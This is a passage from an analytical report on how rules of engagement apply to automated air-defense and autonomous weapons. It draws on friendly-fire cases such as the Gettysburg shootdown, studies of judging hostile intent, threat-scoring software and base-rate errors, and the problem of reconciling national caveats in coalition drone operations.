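Hodges decided to fire. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting for the captain, and the air defense officer were also involved. Public accounts do not identify who first called the jets missiles. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered a partial answer from unnamed sources in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the Navy released its findings. By his account, one operator received a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then lost track of the jet while the helicopter was landing, and when the radar found it again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar signals but reported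 this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software.

Eyer also wrote that the ships had orders to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". That wording matches the definition of weapons free, although he links it to air defense warning red, a separate setting. Shukla gives self-defense as the grounds for firing. Under weapons free, the crew could have fired without deciding that the jets were missiles.

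### The lock that opened

According to Eyer, Aegis automatically challenges a target before any launch and will not let the crew fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. This check is simple, and the crew cannot reason their way around it. But Eyer reports that friend-or-foe replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports were all getting stuck in the ship's software. The check cannot distinguish a reply the software has lost from one that was never sent, so the ship could still fire.

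Navy officials have confirmed part of this. One told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct Aegis deficiencies, TWZ reports. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

The Navy could have set the lock to open only when the friend-or-foe system was known to be working. But with eleven failures a day, such a lock might also have stopped the ship from firing at real missiles earlier that night. A better rule might withdraw automatic permission when the system fails and require a second check. On 21 December a call to the carrier could have provided that check, because its approach controllers were already in contact with the leading jet.

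### Why nobody stopped the second shot

The strike group used command by negation, so the Gettysburg could fire unless a superior objected. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not speak up as forcefully as their training required. According to Eyer, someone aboard the carrier said over the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not press the point.

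Air Force Times reports that the strike group staff first noticed trouble when the group's lawyer saw friendly symbols where a missile should have been. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the admiral, did not order a stop for almost five minutes.

The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That would have been hard, because the launches were only about 40 seconds apart and the admiral's staff first had to work out what the first missile had been fired at. The veto would have been more useful earlier, if the admiral had known about the faulty equipment and required permission for every shot. Shukla similarly argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults call for tighter control.

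The ship also tracked a third Super Hornet as a target but did not fire at it.

### Rule, input or people?

The three cases failed in different places.

| Case | Coded rule | Inputs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad for the missiles Iraq had | No friendly reply; backup codes not loaded | Followed their rules and training |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Not public | Jet classified as a ballistic missile | Readied the launchers, apparently without meaning to fire |
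| Gettysburg, 2024 | The lock treated a lost reply like a missing one | Friendly replies and position reports lost; faulty data links | Captain fired despite contrary evidence; others did not report faults or object forcefully |

In the Tornado case, correcting either the criteria or the friend-or-foe equipment would probably have saved the aircraft. The operators followed their instructions, so blaming them would have fixed little. Responsibility is harder to assign in the Gettysburg case. Investigators faulted the captain's decision given all the information available, but much of that information never reached him.

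Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them even when other evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crews' training encouraged it. On the Gettysburg, investigators also found that people relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Part of the mistake was that the new watch took a missing friendly reply as meaningful when the system that received replies was unreliable. Advice to trust machines less would not help everywhere, since the Vincennes's crew went wrong by trusting one another's reports over correct data. Crews need to see which inputs have failed while they are relying on them.

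Adding human approval, the remedy the Defense Science Board favored, also has limits. People chose to fire in both the Tornado and Gettysburg incidents, but their approval added little protection because they relied on the same wrong air picture that the software used.

The Navy changes this software during wars too. Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, had already fielded updates for destroyers fighting in the Red Sea. The details are not public. An update that changed how the system recognizes a missile could change what a ship fires at without changing its rules of engagement, so the people who approve the rules should probably see such updates too.

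### Engagements that went right

On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had by then tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023 without hitting an American warship.

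Some of these defenses left no time for discussion. In January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship. A missile flying at 550 knots covers a nautical mile in under seven seconds.

Patriot units also performed well against the targets they were designed for. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth a probable success. In June 2025 Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and by the American count Patriot crews intercepted 13. Qatar had closed its airspace shortly beforehand, so there were few friendly aircraft for the crews to mistake for missiles.

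The Navy does not publish how many of its engagements ran automatically, or how often a crew stopped the system from firing at a friendly aircraft, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for each mode.

In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, so the risk to any one flight was tiny. But the board describes only eleven targets that the units fired at, the nine missiles and these two jets. Nearly one in five of those targets was friendly.

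## Can a machine judge a hostile act or hostile intent?

The software in Patriot and Aegis classifies contacts as, for example, missiles, friendly jets or unknowns. A crew that fires in self-defense also has to judge what a contact is doing or is about to do. Machines can detect many hostile acts because a missile launch or a burst of gunfire gives off heat, light and sound. Hostile intent is harder to judge because it requires predicting what someone else will do.

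### What the two terms cover

Under the US standing rules, which *Rules of Engagement* reprints in part, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that the proper authority has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of them. Both terms also cover force or threats of force that would hinder a mission, including the recovery of American personnel or vital government property.

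Under the model rules by Cole and colleagues, hostile intent exists when forces reasonably believe that an attack is imminent, and the threat must combine capability with intention. An angry man in a rowing boat may have only the intention, and an allied destroyer has only the capability. A camera or radar can often establish capability by recognizing a gun or a type of ship, but evidence of intention has to come from behavior and circumstances.

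### How soon is "imminent"?

In the American rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) uses more than 75 interviews to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied these ideas in Afghanistan. The three European armies generally limited self-defense to an attack under way or about to start. American soldiers could probably have fired in self-defense on the men with the donkey in NATO's training scenario, while European soldiers would usually have needed a rule such as 42-1 to do so.

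The argument for the American view is that troops may have no later chance to stop such bombers. Once the bomb is in the road, it can kill someone without further action. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow right of self-defense put troops at much higher risk of dying.

*Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticizes the American rules for defining "imminent" only by what it does not mean and for setting no limit on how far in the future a threat can be. Air strikes, searches and escalation of force (graduated warnings before deadly force, mostly at checkpoints and convoys) often depend on judgments of hostile intent. In Afghanistan they killed 2,050 civilians from 2008 to 2013, about 70 percent of the civilian deaths that pro-government forces caused. Public reports do not show how many of those deaths followed a mistaken judgment,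 so nobody can say how many a narrower definition would have prevented.

A programmer could turn "immediate" into a number, such as the seconds until a weapon could hit, but the American wording doesn't give one. In March 2016 American aircraft struck a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 fighters. Officials justified the strike as self-defense against an attack that the fighters were planning. Software that covered this case could not rely on a short countdown. It would need evidence of the fighters' plans, and radar cannot supply that.

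### Why some countries tie the terms to the mission

Cole and colleagues treat hostile act and hostile intent as triggers for self-defense, but note that some countries connect them with accomplishing the mission instead. Gaston traces the difference to where each country thinks a soldier's right of self-defense comes from. The United States derives it from the state's right to defend itself, which American officials interpret broadly. Britain, France and Germany derive it from domestic criminal law, so a soldier has roughly the same right as a civilian facing an attacker.

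The right of self-defence rarely covers attacking a man who is watching a convoy and talking on a phone. European governments therefore gave their troops a separate permission for such cases, which commanders could withhold. In Afghanistan, British forces used rule 421 to attack someone who showed hostile intent but was not about to attack, and rule 422 to attack someone who had committed a hostile act that fell short of an actual attack. By May 2009 the British commander in Helmand had made both standing rules, so troops there no longer had to request them.

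A machine would need to know which country's rules of engagement applied before it could act on its judgment. Under American rules, a finding of hostile intent would allow self-defense, whatever the limits on the mission. Under British rules, the same finding might not allow any action until the software had confirmed that rule 421 was in effect.

### What the indicators leave out

Cole and colleagues list seven kinds of behavior that may show hostile intent, but warn that no checklist can determine whether intent is hostile. Interpreting each behavior depends partly on what sensors can measure and partly on context.

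| Indicator | What sensors can measure | What needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming or directing weapons | Direction of a barrel or launcher | Whether the crew is only drilling |
| Adopting an attack profile | Course, speed and height | Whether a landing jet or an airliner would fly the same path |
| Closing to weapon-release range | Distance and closing speed | What weapons it carries, and where else the route leads |
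| Illuminating with radar or laser | Frequency, pattern and direction of the signal | Whether it is an exercise or a reply to one's own radar |
| Passing targeting information | That someone is transmitting | What the message contains and who receives it |
| Laying mines or preparing to | Objects going over the side | Whether they are mines or fishing gear |
| Ignoring queries and warnings | Time since the warning; any change of course | Whether anyone heard and understood it |

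Software can use some context if people supply it in advance, such as a flight timetable, a chart of fishing grounds or the usual traffic on a road. But people also misread context. A British journalist on patrol in Helmand saw American soldiers shoot a man crossing a river because he was carrying a yellow plastic container of the kind bomb makers used. People also used these containers to fetch water, and the man was unarmed. A classifier trained on bombing incidents could learn the same false association and repeat the mistake at every post that used the software.

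Opponents also learn the indicators. Soldiers told Gaston that Taliban fighters would shoot and then drop their weapons because they had learned that many foreign troops could not fire on an unarmed man.

### Testing a contact's intentions

Cole and colleagues advise forces to probe a contact when there is time. Forces can query or warn it, signal with light or noise, put up a physical barrier, change course and speed to see whether the contact keeps its attack profile, illuminate it with fire-control radar, or fire warning shots. Several of these steps also appear in escalation-of-force procedures.

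A machine could carry out most of these steps quickly and keep a perfect log. The radar step is dangerous, though, because radar illumination is also on the list of hostile indicators. If two automated ships tested each other this way, each could record the other's test as hostile intent.

Changing the ship's course is probably the most useful test, because an attacker has to turn to follow and an airliner has no reason to. It also does not depend on a pilot hearing a warning on the right frequency. Warnings at checkpoints have a poor record. In the UN counts used by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 205 of the 2,050 deaths came from escalation of force and similar protective measures. One American commander told Gaston of a car that sped toward a checkpoint because a pregnant woman inside needed a hospital.

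### How software scores a track

Threat-evaluation software estimates a contact's position and speed from successive sensor readings, then uses them to calculate features such as its distance, closing speed and heading relative to the place being defended. It may also estimate the type of aircraft or boat. It combines these estimates into a score or a label.

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the evidence. Bayizere (2026), in *DroneShield-AI*, describes a drone-warning system that uses

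T = 0.35R + 0.25A + 0.30V + 0.10C

where R, A and V come from radio, sound and camera detectors, C represents context, and T runs from 0 to 1. A score from 0.65 to 0.85 counts as critical and calls for an immediate response. Bayizere chose these thresholds at the design stage and has not calibrated them, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of attack.

In an early version, the formula for fusing the three detectors' results took each detector's confidence that there was no drone as confidence that there was one. When Bayizere gave the detectors only background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the fused score was 0.68, which is critical. To an operator, that score would have looked like three sensors agreeing on a threat. Bayizere fixed the fault.

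Other software applies rules to a contact's position, heading and movement. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program designed to advise a fighter pilot. Every second, the program estimates which of eight types a target belongs to. It then checks whether the distance is shrinking, whether the target's nose points at the pilot's plane, and, if the target is behind, whether it is flying in roughly the same direction as the pilot. The program labels a fighter hostile if it is flying an attack pattern and suspicious if it is not. It also labels an airliner suspicious if it is flying an attack pattern.

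The program can also report that a target is "bomber or airliner" when the evidence does not separate them, which is safer than a confident guess. When new evidence strongly contradicts its current conclusion, it drops that conclusion and starts again. A standard method without this reset gave early evidence too much weight and judged intent with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 93 percent for the program. The reset is a sensible safeguard against the kind of error the crew of the Vincennes made when they held on to an early report of an F-14.

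### How good are the results?

The 93 percent is weak evidence that the program can recognize real intentions. Bhutia and colleagues simulated all 4,000 flights because no public data existed. They labeled each second of flight as attacking or not with the same geometric rules that supplied the program's inputs. The test therefore mostly measured how well the program reproduced the team's own definition of an attack. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015), an early neural-network study, had already raised the underlying problem that the meaning of hostility depends on the observer.

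The simulated airliners also flew at only 75 to 105 meters per second. Iran Air 655 was flying at about 195 meters per second when the Vincennes fired on it, and the fighter was the only airplane in the simulation that could fly that fast. When the team added heavy random noise to the data, the program's accuracy in judging intent fell to 78 percent. The simulation included no attempts to deceive the program.

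Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AeroIntent*. They simulated 990 drone flights from 22 flight scripts, each with one of five purposes: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. They kept one script for each purpose out of the training data, so the program had to recognize a strike, for example, from a flight pattern it had not been trained on. Their best program, a language model that also read radar data and a camera image, was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

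The real figure could be better or worse than that. The simulation paired every script with every payload, from nothing to a bomb or a missile, so a drone carrying a bomb was as likely to be passing through as attacking. Outside a simulation, a visible bomb would be strong evidence of hostile intent. But the simulator also identified which radar returns came from the drone, which is difficult in itself.

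Timing may matter more than average accuracy. Bayizere's intent classifier scored 95 percent on simulated drone flights, and a much simpler program scored 90. But the signs that separate an attack from other flights appear only in the last five to eight seconds, when the drone steadies its heading and starts to descend. A drone flying at 30 meters per second is then 150 to 240 meters away. If a commander lets the machine fire only once those signs appear, there will be no time to give a warning or call headquarters.

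These studies do not compare a machine with a trained crew watching the same contacts. That comparison would be useful because people are also poor at judging hostile intent. A US Defense Department study that Gaston cites found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

### When a 99 percent detector is usually wrong

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If a fraction *p* of all tracks is hostile, the chance that a flagged track is hostile is

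0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

As with Patriot's warnings in 2003, the result depends heavily on *p*. The table counts 100,000 tracks.

| | 1 track in 1,000 is hostile | 1 track in 20 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 5,000 |
| Attackers flagged | 99 | 4,950 |
| Others flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | 9% | 84% |

A commander might set the system to fire when the chance of attack is above 80 percent, which is the right threshold if a mistaken shot does four times as much harm as a mistaken delay. In quiet times the assumed rate of hostile tracks is 1 in 1,000, so the system calculates a 9 percent chance of attack for each flagged track and holds fire. If someone raises the assumed rate to 1 in 20 after an intelligence warning, the system calculates 84 percent for the same tracks with the same sensor readings, and fires at all of them.

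If the warning was false and the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, the system will hit 999 innocent craft along with 99 attackers. Counting each missed attack as one unit of harm and each innocent craft hit as four, firing causes 3,996 units of harm, while holding fire would have caused 99. If instead the true rate rises to 1 in 20 and nobody updates the system, it will hold fire against 4,950 attackers that it has correctly flagged.

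The assumed rate therefore works like a weapons control status. Changing it can move the system from never firing to firing at every flag, so only someone with the authority to loosen the status should be able to change it. The system can also check the assumed rate against its own record. At 1 in 20 it should flag about 12 of every 200 tracks, and at 1 in 1,000 only about 2. If an alert has lasted for hundreds of tracks with hardly any flags, the assumed rate is probably too high. This check will not help with the first few contacts after a warning.

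Probing a contact can help show whether it is hostile, but some probes are much more informative than others. Suppose a flagged track has a 9 percent chance of being hostile, and the ship sends a radio warning. If 95 percent of attackers ignore the warning, and so do 40 percent of innocent pilots, who may be busy or on another frequency, silence raises that chance to only about 19 percent. Now suppose the ship changes course instead, and 95 percent of attackers turn to follow it but only 2 percent of others happen to. A contact that follows is then about 82 percent likely to be hostile.

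A second detector as good as the original would raise the 9 percent to 91, provided that the two made their mistakes independently.

Real detectors show the same effect. In recordings from a public dataset, Bayizere's radio detector missed 13 of 1,776 samples that contained a drone and raised false alarms on 14 of 384 that did not. If only one sample in 1,000 contained a drone, fewer than 3 alarms in 100 would be real. Detecting a drone is also easier than judging hostile intent, which this detector does not attempt.

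### Does an uncrewed craft have a right of self-defense?

The machine has no rights, so the legal dispute is whether the people responsible for an uncrewed boat or aircraft may have it use force to protect itself. The US standing rules date from 2005 and the model rules from 2009, and lawyers must apply their general terms to craft that the drafters had little reason to consider.

The argument for letting uncrewed craft defend themselves starts from the American definitions. A hostile act includes force against US forces, and a navy's armed drone is arguably part of those forces. A commander must defend the unit, and the published definition does not make that duty depend on someone being aboard each craft. There is also a practical argument that an opponent could ram or capture uncrewed craft at little risk if they could never defend themselves.

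The argument against a right of self-defense for the craft is that it is property. In countries that derive a soldier's right of self-defense from criminal law, that right exists to protect people. Cole and colleagues put the rules on protecting property in a separate series from those on self-defense, and note that some national laws restrict the use of force, especially deadly force, to defend property. The *Rules of Engagement* chapter, written by Army lawyers, says that in most operations short of war, troops may not use deadly force to protect property that is not essential to the mission.

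The model rules also treat force in self-defense as a last resort. An uncrewed boat can often flee, and its owner can accept losing it, but nobody could ask a crew to accept the loss of a boat they are aboard.

Governments have often chosen not to shoot when others interfered with their drones. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took an unarmed American sea drone under tow in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter to recover it. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. The United States protested but did not use force. That may have been a policy choice, so it does not prove that American lawyers thought force would be unlawful.

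The American rules offer a way to avoid part of the dispute, because they let the proper authority designate property that forces may defend. A government could name the uncrewed craft that qualify and specify how much force each may use. An officer could then check that permission before launch.

### May a machine shoot first?

A human crew may shoot before the enemy does because they could be killed if they wait. That reason does not apply to a craft without a crew, so even if force to protect the craft is lawful, it does not follow that the machine may fire on a prediction of attack.

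In the discussion of crises, the threshold for firing was *E* / (*E* + *L*), where *E* is the harm of a mistaken shot and *L* is the harm of a mistaken delay. If a mistaken shot and the loss of a crewed boat would each do 10 units of harm, the threshold is 50 percent. If the boat is uncrewed and its loss would do only 0.5 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 95 percent. Even if 1 track in 20 were hostile, the probability that a track flagged by the 99 percent detector was hostile would be below that threshold.

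Supporters of an earlier shot can reply that *L* includes more than the machine. An uncrewed picket boat may be the only protection a ship with 300 people aboard has against a missile. The American right of unit self-defense covers other US forces nearby, so the case for firing first is strong here. An adversary who knows that a drone always takes the first hit before firing would also have good reason to shoot first, since one shot may be enough.

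But an exception for protecting others can expand to cover nearly every case. Gaston found that American aircraft could claim self-defense on behalf of any US or designated partner troops within a large area of operations. If a drone could do the same, it would almost always have someone to protect. A tighter rule would let it fire first only when the contact threatened a particular crewed ship or base, and would otherwise have it warn, retreat or let itself be hit.

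The threshold falls again if the approaching craft is also uncrewed. If a mistaken shot then counts as a loss of 1 unit, and losing the defending boat still counts as 0.5, firing makes sense when the probability that the craft is hostile is above about 67 percent. But the machine would first have to establish that nobody was aboard, and a small boat under remote control can look just like one with a fisherman at the wheel.

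## How do coalitions cope with different national rules?

The American and European troops who judged hostile intent differently in Afghanistan served in the same NATO-led force. Each government had accepted the alliance's rules of engagement but could add national caveats, which limit what its own forces may do in a coalition. Staff officers have handled these differences with charts, liaison officers and telephone calls. Networks that connect one country's radar to another's drone now need a way to handle them too.

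### Where caveats come from

Some caveats come from a country's constitution. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed missions abroad, and parliament's mandates set where German troops may go. In 2006 the court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. That limit probably still applies to a German pilot patrolling for NATO.

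Other caveats come from treaties. A country that has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines cannot lay them for a coalition, even if an ally that never joined can. Cole and colleagues add that governments may read the same treaty differently, or apply different parts of the law of armed conflict because they disagree about whether a war is international. Some caveats come from policy, such as a government's refusal to let its soldiers do police work.

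NATO asks countries to declare their caveats when they offer troops. Some caveats become known only when a commander gives an order and the contingent's senior officer says they must first consult their government.

In an air campaign, each country usually posts an officer to the operations center, called the red card holder, who can refuse any target assigned to that country's aircraft. To use this veto well, the officer needs good information about the target. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory at Hawija, in Iraq, and the explosives inside wrecked the surrounding neighborhood and killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American information about the target.

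### Afghanistan

General James Jones, NATO's top commander in Europe, counted about 100 national caveats in 2006 and thought about half of them significant for operations. His successor, General John Craddock, still complained of more than 70 in October 2008. These totals are a poor measure of the problem because they leave out undeclared caveats, and because a ban on troops leaving their own province counts the same as a minor restriction on paperwork.

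In 2008, a German caveat allowed a Taliban commander to escape, according to Der Spiegel. German commandos had closed in on the man, whom they linked to a bombing in Baghlan that had killed dozens of people, many of them schoolchildren. They had authority to capture him but not to kill him unless he threatened them.

*NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, compares the countries in the force. Governments made up of several parties tended to impose tighter caveats than those led by a president or a single party, because more people had to agree to each risk. Where one leader could decide, that leader's own views mattered more. Canadian commanders in Kabul at first had to call Ottawa before risky operations. After 2005 a new defense chief, Rick Hillier, gave them much more freedom, though Canada's constitution had not changed. Denmark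 had a multiparty government but imposed few limits, which Auerswald and Saideman explain by its parties leaning right.

Caveats also spread the danger unevenly. In Afghanistan, Denmark lost 43 soldiers from a force of about 750 at its height, while Germany lost fewer than 60 from a force of about 5,000, so the Danish death rate was roughly five times as high. Most of that gap probably reflects where they served. The Danes were in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, while a caveat kept the Germans mainly in the quieter north.

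### Kosovo and Libya

On 17 and 18 March 2004, ethnic Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo, where NATO had about 18,000 troops. Nineteen people died, and rioters burned hundreds of homes and about 30 Serbian Orthodox churches and monasteries. Some contingents could not leave their sectors or take part in riot control. German law did not let German soldiers use tear gas abroad, so they had few options between verbal warnings and live fire. They did not shoot, and much of the Serbian quarter of Prizren burned. Germany later changed the law.

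Caveats were only one cause. NATO also had little warning, many of its soldiers had no riot training, and violence broke out in dozens of places at once. The clearest lesson, from the tear gas rule, is that banning a mild measure can leave troops with only deadly force.

In 2011, all 28 NATO members approved the air campaign in Libya, but only eight bombed targets on the ground. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, said that June that Denmark and Norway had provided 12 percent of the allied strike aircraft and hit about a third of the targets. Dutch jets patrolled the no-fly zone without bombing. Sweden, which was not yet a member, sent reconnaissance jets, and its parliament at first limited them to supporting the no-fly zone. Germany withdrew its crew members from NATO's radar planes over the Mediterranean, so national caveats already applied to sensors as well as weapons.

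NATO kept its 2011 Libya campaign going for seven months by giving each country the work its government allowed. The main argument for caveats, the limits countries place on their own forces, is that they make participation politically possible. A parliament that must choose between bombing and staying home may choose to stay home. Dutch jets flew patrols instead, which left other countries' jets free to strike. The argument is weaker on the ground, where restricted troops still need supplies and sometimes protection. Japan's engineers in Iraq from 2004 to 2006 depended on Dutch, British and Australian soldiers to protect them. An ally's help is usually worth accepting its declared caveats, because a commander can plan around them. A commander may discover an undeclared caveat only when it is too late to send anyone else.

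### A chart of who may do what

The handbook by Cole and colleagues recommends that a multinational headquarters keep a matrix of each country's rules. The handbook's sample matrix covers four invented countries enforcing sanctions at sea.

| Action | Nation A | Nation B | Nation C | Nation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending other countries' units | Yes | Yes | Yes | With permission |
| Warning shots | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
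| Disabling fire | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Searching and detaining people | With permission | No | No | With permission |
| Compliant boarding | No | No | No | Yes |
| Non-compliant boarding | No | No | No | Yes |
| Opposed boarding | No | No | No | Only if the threat of resistance is low |

"With permission" means that the ship must ask a higher authority first. The chart shows that only Nation D's ships can board a smuggler, so planners should keep at least one near the main shipping route. A Nation B ship may fire warning shots but may not use disabling fire, so if a smuggler ignores the shots, the Nation B captain has to call another country's ship. The entry for opposed boarding seems almost to contradict itself, and somebody should ask Nation D what it means before a boarding party sets out.

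At least one country can do each of the seven things, but the only one all four can do is defend each other's units, and Nation D must ask before doing that. A force that adopted only the rules everyone shared would give up the purpose of its mission. The handbook therefore advises countries to negotiate their differences instead of settling for the "lowest common denominator". Where they cannot agree, they should tell one another how their rules differ whenever feasible. The drafters thought it critical that the force commander know each country's rules.

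### Three American jets over Kuwait

Coalition partners can also fire on each other. Early on 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Jennings (2026) noted in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* that the American statement did not identify the Kuwaiti unit that fired.

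Observers first suspected a ground-based missile battery, but later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. According to Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single jet launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes an apparently genuine video of the F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The short range suggests a heat-seeking missile, which the American crews might not have noticed until it exploded.

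It is much harder to explain why the pilot fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot onto the wrong aircraft, but thought even that was barely plausible for three jets in a row. Another pilot raised the possibility that the attack was deliberate, which Newdick found hard to believe. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb an American base in Kuwait, and that their raid had confused the defenders. Iran has an obvious interest in that story. Binnie (2026), who reported on the interview in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, also described the claim that one F/A-18 shot down all three jets as uncorroborated.

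The public still had no full explanation for the loss of the three F-15Es in late September, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as lost to friendly fire without giving a cause.

None of these accounts gives a difference between Kuwaiti and American rules of engagement as a cause. Such mistakes also happen under a single set of rules. CBS News reported that another American aircraft brought down the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after looking at them from close range, killing 26 people.

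### A drone that answers to three governments

European countries now share much of the work of air defense. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Dutch and Polish jets fired on them, an Italian radar plane helped monitor the airspace and German Patriot batteries stood ready. In 2026, Romanian pilots shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The European Commission wants to link sensors and interceptors along the eastern border and aims to have the system fully working by the end of 2027.

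Suppose one state builds an interceptor drone, a second launches it, and it flies over a third. The launching state's rules of engagement come first, because its officers order the mission and it is responsible for what its armed forces do. The third state controls its airspace and can attach conditions to its consent to the flight. If the drone flies under NATO command, the alliance's rules apply as well.

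The state that built a drone normally has no say over the rules of engagement, but it can attach conditions to the sale. In 2022, for example, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. The builder's engineers also choose the software's default settings. If nobody changes those defaults, they may work like rules of engagement that no government approved.

Allies that share sensor data may have different rules for using it to identify a target. Since October, Polish pilots have been able to use Ukrainian data to identify an intruder. A Dutch pilot flying over Poland might see the same track, but public documents do not show whether Dutch rules accept it as positive identification. A "hostile" label reflects the sender's criteria, so the crew that receives it needs to see the evidence behind it, and software should send that evidence with the label.

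### Merging three sets of rules

Suppose the interceptor carries a jammer, a gun and a small missile, and is flying near a border. The builder's sales contract forbids firing the missile within 20 kilometers of any border and has no other terms on weapons. The launching state's orders permit the gun and the missile but do not cover jamming. The host state permits jamming and missiles but prohibits gunfire, because stray rounds would land on villages.

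| Weapon | Builder's contract | Launching state's orders | Host state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Permitted |
| Gun | Not mentioned | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Missile | Prohibited here | Permitted | Permitted |

A cautious programmer might allow only the weapons that all three governments permit, which is easy to compute because the program just checks whether a weapon is on every list. In a contract, a use that no clause forbids is normally allowed, so the builder allows the jammer and the gun. The launching state's orders follow the restrictive default of NATO's rules, under which anything not authorized is forbidden, and they authorize only the gun and the missile. The host allows the jammer and the missile. Any two of the three governments agree on one weapon, but no weapon is on all three lists, so the drone may not use any of them to stop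 the intruder.

A program can get the wrong answer by misreading gaps in the rules. If it treated every gap as permission, it would use the jammer, which the launching state never authorized. If it treated every gap as a prohibition, it would reach the right result here, but it would also treat the builder's contract as banning all weapons near a border, which cannot be what the buyer paid for.

The overlap between national rules can only shrink or stay the same as more countries join a coalition. If each country had an independent 80 percent chance of allowing a given weapon, three countries would all allow it about half the time, ten countries about 11 percent of the time, and all 32 NATO members less than 0.1 percent of the time. Real rules overlap much more than that, because allies have signed many of the same treaties and talk to each other.

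If the launching state agreed to add one rule permitting jamming, the drone in the example could use its jammer within everyone's limits. The states would have to negotiate this before the flight, because an intruder flying at 180 kilometers per hour covers 30 kilometers during a ten-minute call to a ministry.

A network could also divide the work so that the host jammed the intruder from the ground with its own equipment while the drone only tracked it. The Sanremo matrix is meant to work this way, with each task going to a country whose rules allow it. The risk is that software that selects a permitted shooter would keep choosing the country with the loosest rules, while the stricter countries' radars found the targets. A government could end up helping with attacks that its own pilots would have to refuse. To prevent that, it could insist on approving each use of its data in an attack,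 though this would add delay.

All of these methods need the rules as input, and countries classify many of their caveats. A government that loaded its caveats into a shared system would be trusting every partner's technicians and security. It could keep its rules on its own computer and answer only yes or no to each proposed shot, like a red card holder in software. But a partner, or a spy in the partner's network, could work out the caveats by sending enough invented cases. The partners would also have to agree in advance to treat silence as a refusal, in case the connection failed. This arrangement would not cover caveats that a minister decides on only when asked.

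## Which engagement limits have been built into autonomous weapons?

The interceptor in that example could stay within three governments' limits only if its software could apply them in flight. Engineers have already built a few such limits into weapons, mainly on where a weapon may search, for how long and for what type of target. Some lawyers want rules of engagement to state these limits directly.

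### Writing rules for the weapon

Boddens Hosang notes that present rules govern a weapon's effects but not how to operate it. For example, a directive may forbid unobserved artillery fire without telling observers how to stay in touch with the gun crews. Boddens Hosang thinks rules for particular weapons may eventually become necessary.

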